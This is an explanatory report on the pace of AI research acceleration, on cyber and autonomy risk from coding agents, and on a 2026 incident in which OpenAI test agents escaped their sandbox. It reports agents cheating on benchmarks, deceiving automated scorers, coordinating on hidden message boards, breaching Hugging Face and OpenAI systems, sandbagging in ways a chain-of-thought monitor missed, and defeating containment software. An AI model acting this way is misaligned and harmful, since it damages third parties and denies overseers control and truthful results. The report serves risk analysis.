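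METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

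METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The central estimate is just under two, and the interval extends well above and below that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as concluding that Anthropic seems already to have crossed the threshold. METR's formal position, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's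 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public estimates had been rising all year. In April, the company described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. Mowshowitz notes that by September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data includes unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public releases could reasonably conclude that one model had made a large jump and the underlying pace had stayed the same.

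The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration may be the same one-off gain arriving later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, but it is not.

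METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mostly over what has happened since. If Anthropic has had a one-off gain from a new training method, its pace should stay at about twice the old rate, but if AI is increasingly doing the research, the pace should keep rising through 2027.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

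In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in November and argued that better prediction is the main source of progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models assigned the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

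OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range at the old rate, and between five and six months at the new one.

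The sevenfold figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the earlier line was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models clearly improved in that time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

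The record also doesn't show why loss began to fall faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the company's spring 2026 model in similar terms. If gw is right, ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power explain most of the speedup, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Distinguishing this from AI-driven research would require data on whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

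Part of the break might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the result. Capability indices show no similar break for OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December, as a hypothesis, that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

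### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. One advantage of loss is that developers can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems made the improvement, so nobody has to settle how much of the research AI did.

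Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He also wants shared measures, and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees problems with using it as a limit. A company that had reached the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also spend the waiting time on better training methods, as Lorica notes. Once the limit rose, the company's next model might then improve by a large step, though the limit is meant to keep steps small.

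Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If the first splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50, and the second appears far ahead. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

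More fundamentally, it is unclear what any given limit on loss would prevent. Pachocki writes that he does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the published record by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on loss is therefore a way to slow down before unknown abilities appear, but it cannot replace tests for known ones. It would also need to be paired with a limit on reinforcement learning, because otherwise developers could repeat the kind of progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 without breaking the limit on loss.

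### Applying OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months, it makes generational improvements five times as fast as in 2024. Critics object that models would reach the threshold too late, that OpenAI defines its terms too loosely to measure, and that the company judges its own compliance.

The objection about lateness rests partly on arithmetic. Three months at five times the 2024 pace produce 15 months' worth of progress, and six months produce 30. The pace would also have to rise to that level first, and if it climbed steadily over one year, OpenAI would make 36 months' worth of progress during the climb. After three to six months at the full pace, the total would be 51 to 66 months' worth. Progress would reach double the 2024 rate, the level in Anthropic's threshold, three months into the climb.

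The superhuman-scientist indicator is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI's tests are poorly suited to detecting whether a model meets it. The top score on PostTrainBench Lite requires only matching the reference model, and the debugging test contains only bugs that OpenAI's researchers have already solved. An agent can beat the best human result on NanoGPT, but the task only involves training a very small model.

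The lack of a definition matters even more because OpenAI's own data from 2026 support opposite conclusions. Measured by pretraining loss, the company has improved about seven times as fast since February as it did before, which is above the fivefold pace and has lasted for several months. Capability indices show no such change. OpenAI could therefore have crossed the threshold or be nowhere near it, depending on which measure counts as a "generational improvement". The threshold also requires the model itself to cause the improvement, which gw's explanation would largely rule out. But nobody has published an analysis of what caused OpenAI's improvement like the one METR attempted for Anthropic.

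OpenAI could answer much of this objection by naming a measure, saying how many months "several" means and explaining how it will estimate AI's contribution. The result would still be imprecise. METR had a year of data and unusual access, yet its interval ran from about a fifth below its central estimate to almost half above it. With the same relative error, a true fivefold acceleration would give a range of roughly fourfold to sevenfold. That could distinguish a fivefold acceleration from an ordinary year but not from a fourfold acceleration, and a few months of data would leave more uncertainty.

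One proposed replacement is to stop when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher might need to write a paper for a leading conference. An outside body could check this, and the rule would take effect before a model had spent months accelerating research. However, testers would need tasks that take skilled people two months, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison. Given the trouble that Kinniment and colleagues describe with today's models, such a threshold might be clear but impossible to apply in time.

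### What outside assessors can change

OpenAI has relied more on its own judgement when assessing self-improvement than when assessing other risks. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, but none tested self-improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, the security lab Irregular ran its own hacking tests, while the self-improvement section of the system card contains only five tests, all run by OpenAI.

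Both companies have since brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

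METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how outside review can give the public more than a company's own wording. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

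But the public still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could share its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers now have to trust METR about the details instead of having to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR took no payment for the work and does not sell models.

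Outside assessors have weakened the objection that companies certify their own models, but they haven't removed it. They can contradict a company in public, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold in July. But the company that built a model still decides whether it has crossed a threshold and what to do about it. OpenAI's agreements would better answer its critics if they had an outside assessor judge whether a model has crossed the Critical threshold and required OpenAI to publish the verdict before training continued.

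## Why better coding and computer use were expected to raise cyber and autonomy risks

Companies pay for agents that write software and operate ordinary programs, so developers compete to make models better at both. AI developers have long expected this to raise the risks from cyberattacks and autonomy, because both draw on largely the same skills as coding and computer use. A model could become good at breaking into computer systems as a by-product of learning to program well.

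### The same skills for different purposes

Suppose a shop's payment page fails for some customers, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent runs the program, reads the error message, guesses the cause, changes a line and runs the program again. If the guess was wrong, it undoes the change and tries another. Someone trying to find a security flaw in the same page works in much the same way, but looks for an input that makes the program do something its programmer never intended. An agent that has to keep itself running also needs these skills, because servers fail and accounts get closed.

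| Skill | In ordinary work | In a cyberattack | In running unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | Installing and testing a program | Exploring a computer after breaking in | Starting a copy on a rented server |
| Debugging | Finding out why a payment fails | Turning a flaw into a working attack | Repairing a copy that has stopped responding |
| Recovering from errors | Undoing a change that broke the page | Trying another way in | Moving to a new provider when an account closes |
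| Navigating accounts and interfaces | Updating customer records | Using a stolen login | Opening accounts and paying bills |
| Holding a plan | Finishing a large change over several days | Linking many small steps into one intrusion | Keeping enough money for next month's servers |

Computer use matters because much of the world's software has no convenient interface for other programs. Bank websites, online marketplaces and administrators' control panels are designed for a person with a screen and a mouse. An agent limited to the command line can't do much with them, but one that can read a screen and click can use almost any software an employee can.

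The skills used in ordinary software work only partly overlap with those needed for cyberattacks. Programmers rarely need to hide what they are doing or get past defenders who respond to them. A model trained mainly on such work should therefore be better at finding flaws than at staying unnoticed.

### What developers predicted

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, ordinary coding skill could be enough to move a model to Medium for autonomy. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI rated the model Low for both cybersecurity and autonomy. Eight weeks later, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, which the company attributed to better coding and research engineering. In February 2025, deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, became the company's first model to reach Medium for cybersecurity.

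When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it similarly thought the ability might worsen the catastrophic risks of later models. It preferred to release it while its models were still at the second AI Safety Level, so that it could deal with the safety problems before the stakes rose. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, warned that agents might operate outside anyone's control and that attackers might hijack them.

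By December 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach High, its next cybersecurity threshold. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, had not reached that level, but said it was planning its releases with further growth in cybersecurity capabilities in mind.

Except for the last one, these predictions gave a direction but no date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. The companies were also making predictions about their own products, and they could see unreleased models that outsiders could not. Still, they described in advance how better coding and computer use would raise these risks.

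### Why small gains in reliability matter

If an agent completes each step of a job with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps would therefore take the agent from failing most 100-step jobs to completing most of them.

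By the same formula, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 69-step job half the time. That length rises to 138 steps at 99.5% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job that the agent completes half the time.

An agent can also reduce its effective error rate by catching and repairing its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting failure. Debugging and recovery therefore have a large effect on how long an agent can work alone.

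Real steps don't fit this arithmetic exactly, because some mistakes do no harm and one misunderstanding at the start can spoil everything after it. But the arithmetic explains how models that seemed only slightly better on short tests could suddenly take on much longer work.

Misuse may become practical before a model is reliable enough for most employers. An agent with a 37% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Someone attacking a poorly monitored server can accept four failures, but a company that lets an agent change its customer database can't, because each failed attempt might damage the records.

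### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) turned this idea into a measure called the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a model's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

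The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The people in METR's tests are comparable to new employees or freelancers, because they lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

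The horizon originally doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, when the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra used that trend to make a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within two months, METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

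Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Opus 4.6 came out seven months before Astra, and growth at that rate would have turned its 12-hour horizon into about 46 hours over that time. A 40-hour week is also about the top of the range Cotra had considered likely.

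### How much the horizon can show

The exact number is not very reliable for tasks this long. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of their human completion times are also estimates.

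The speed of improvement in METR's time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

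Two tenfold increases in an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in the horizon was therefore easier than the chart suggests. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to what METR assumes, so this doesn't explain the growth in 2026.

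Cheating is a larger problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, sometimes looked for the answers instead of doing the work, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected result. Sol's estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counts these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lower figure is a better measure of what Sol can do without cheating, but security teams worry about the skill that produced the higher one, because an intruder doesn't have to follow the rules of a test.

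### Horizons at higher reliability

A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. If a model fails at a constant rate λ per hour of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(t) = e^(−λt)

The success rate falls to 50% at t = 0.693/λ and to 80% at t = 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223 ÷ 0.693). A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 35 minutes.

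The measured gap is wider. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of about 0.13. This is probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard. A model that always fails certain kinds of task will fail some short ones, which lowers its 80% horizon, even though it easily completes some long ones. Repeated attempts are therefore less useful, since trying again can overcome random slips but not the lack of a necessary skill.

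### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can check, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were affecting the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A success rate just under half on tasks of that length implies a horizon of around three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

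The gap between estimated and real-world time horizons grows when the required reliability is higher. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the real-world horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

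Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to agents may be impossible. If a tenth of the tasks can't be done as asked, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% success overall. With a constant failure rate, that alone would roughly halve the 80% horizon, but most of Naam's 33-fold gap would remain.

METR's own new tasks support one of Naam's points, that models are weaker when the work takes judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its research, and Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came closest.

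Which horizon is the better guide depends on the kind of risk. Trying to exploit a software flaw resembles METR's tasks, because the agent can see whether the attempt worked and can often try again. Surviving for months without help is more like the messy work inside companies, where nobody has defined success and a bad decision may not show for weeks. On this reading, the evidence that cyber risk is rising rapidly is stronger than the evidence that an agent could sustain itself for long.

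### Coding and computer-use benchmarks

Older benchmarks show how quickly the underlying skills improved. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. In 2023, the best model solved about 2% of them. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier subset of checked problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024, and the best models passed 80% about a year later.

Scores for computer use started lower. OSWorld tests models on ordinary desktop computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed about 12%. Claude scored 14.9% when Anthropic launched computer use, and the model behind OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, scored 38.1% three months later.

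Developers have since moved to newer tests. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a version of OSWorld 2.0 that gives partial credit and runs without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol at its best score. Because the tasks and scoring have changed, Astra's score doesn't show that it matches the people who took the first test.

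The announcement also makes it possible to compare gains in ordinary skills with gains in cybersecurity:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode Extended | Writing code to a professional standard | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working at a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
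| ExploitGym | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Turning newly published browser flaws into attacks | 5.5% | 39.0% |

In these results, hacking skill did not simply follow coding skill. Astra was barely better than Sol at software engineering by these measures, but scored seven times as high on recent flaws. The largest gain among the ordinary tests was in command-line work, which is closest to what an intruder does. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale. But a developer that watched only its coding scores would have had little warning of the jump in hacking skill.

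One possible explanation is that a working attack requires many steps to all succeed, so a modest improvement in the reliability of each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Scores on a coding test with shorter tasks would rise only modestly.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's framework rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

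In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In September, it rated Astra Critical. Astra remained below High for self-improvement, including on the test of debugging research experiments. The forecasts came true sooner for cybersecurity than for AI research, which would make sense if models improve fastest where they can check their own results. A model can test whether an attack works, but the value of a research direction may stay unclear for months.

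Astra's most striking result, 100% on ExploitBench, was also the least reliable. The test asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the model may have learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI built the version with recent flaws to avoid this problem. Astra scored only 39% on it, but that was a larger improvement over Sol than on the original test, where Sol had already reached 78.5%. Contamination had inflated scores on the original test, which hid part of the improvement.

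OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra real, widely used software to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections, though the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

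Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while Sol solved 34 (15%). On ten longer simulated operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. In a set of smaller exercises, Astra always succeeded at finding flaws and attacking networks, but it evaded detection only 52% of the time. One would expect this weakness in a model that learned many of its skills from ordinary programming.

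The two assessments are hard to reconcile fully. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and direct up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular tested it without internet access. The targets may also have differed in how well their makers had protected them. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but its demonstrations covered only a small number. The Critical rating still looks reasonable given strong but incomplete evidence, because waiting for proof that a model could defeat many such systems would mean deciding after the danger had arrived.

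### How OpenAI delayed and released Astra

The first delay came before the rating. After the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

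On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying subscribers over the next few days. The generally available version helps with reviewing and patching code but refuses more advanced security work, such as building a working attack to prove a flaw exists. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to these advanced capabilities and planned to extend that access to other defenders.

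The framework evidently affected what OpenAI did. The company stopped some work, changed how it trained the model and withheld abilities that customers would have paid for. But it did all this within four weeks of its first warning, and OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the remedy. Its published evidence includes a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its training on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got past the model, so the case for release depends heavily on other safeguards, such as the systems that detect misuse and the restrictions on high-risk accounts.

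### An intruder that works alone

Cyber skill and autonomy are each easier to contain without the other. When a person directs a skilled hacking tool, investigators can look for that person, and the operation slows when they sleep or lose interest. A sandbox can hold an autonomous agent with little hacking skill. A model with both abilities needs no operator, and it may be able to attack the sandbox, access controls and monitoring system, since all of them are software.

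OpenAI therefore prepared for both misuse and misalignment of Astra. It worried that a misaligned model might gain access, evade controls or attack someone's live systems without authorisation, both during OpenAI's own development work and when customers used it.

It tested part of this second risk with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that help contain agents and filter their network traffic. Sol defeated one and Astra defeated ten. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because further barriers surround it. As a rough illustration, suppose a system has three independent barriers, and each model's success rate in this test is its chance of getting past any one of them. Sol would get through all three about once in 10,000 attempts and Astra about once in 11, so a tenfold improvement against one barrier becomes a thousandfold improvement against three.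 Real outer barriers should be much stronger than the software in the test, but an agent that can try many times will find the easiest way through.

Monitoring is supposed to catch an agent before it gets that far. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow 93% of instructions about what its written reasoning should contain, compared with 48% for Sol.

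When researchers asked Astra to work secretly on difficult maths problems during a programming task, a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected the secret work. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide the complex reasoning that a long operation would require. This is somewhat reassuring, but only as long as such an operation is too hard for Astra to manage without writing its reasoning down.

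OpenAI warned in its framework that the combination also makes tests of other risks less trustworthy, because a model that can break into its test environment can find the answers or alter the record of what it did.

### Defence, intent and opportunity

Better hacking skill also helps the people who protect systems. A model that finds a flaw can also write the report and draft the repair. OpenAI had Astra do both after the laboratory tests, then told the software's maintainers about the flaws. Defenders can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and AI developers can give defenders the strongest version of a model first.

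Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast defenders can act on what they learn. A maintainer has to check a fix, publish it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra make weaknesses easier to exploit as well as faster to find. Its safeguards also hinder some defensive work, because a request to prove that a flaw is real can look the same as a request to exploit it.

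A stronger reason to doubt the simple forecast is that a capable model may not be inclined to misbehave. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was both more capable and better behaved than Sol. On computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful or unauthorised actions, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol. In tests modelled on the July breach, Sol without its usual safeguards targeted systems outside its assigned task in about half the runs (OpenAI has published figures of 48% and 56%), while Astra never did.

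These results count against the idea that autonomy risk must rise with skill, but they don't cancel the added risk from greater skill. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove that models will behave reliably in other settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if companies give agents more than twice as much work because they are better at it, the total number of incidents could still rise, and each one would involve a more capable model.

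Opportunity is the factor developers control most directly. They can withhold internet access, limit what an agent may change and stop it when it goes outside its task. But customers want agents that can reach their email, code and accounts, so better coding and computer use create commercial pressure to grant the access that would make a failure serious. Developers face the same pressure in their own research, where they may also run models without the safeguards they use in their public products. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the July breach, which began during one of its own tests.

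## The Hugging Face incident and what it showed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The incident was by far the largest documented case yet of AI agents acting against their developer's intentions, so it is the best available evidence about the risks that developers have listed since 2023.

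### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to see the full extent of what its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Agents had been getting around such limits since May. OpenAI describes a training run on 12 May in which an agent could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning an internal service for installing software into a message board. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led other staff to the board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. The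 volume of activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

By the end of the next day, agents had set up new boards and were back on the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, some of them got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

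Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a separate intrusion, in which agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and realised that the attack had come from their own test. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

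The damage was limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained some internal data and credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

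### Cheating on tasks with no solution

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had first said that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a method that produced the right answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent most of their effort on ways to deceive it.

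Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks, so the break-in gained them nothing.

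Unsolvable tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task could finish it and stop, but one with an impossible task often had days of computing time left and no honest way to pass.

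OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. It found that elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden evaluation files, had become more common and that the training had reinforced it.

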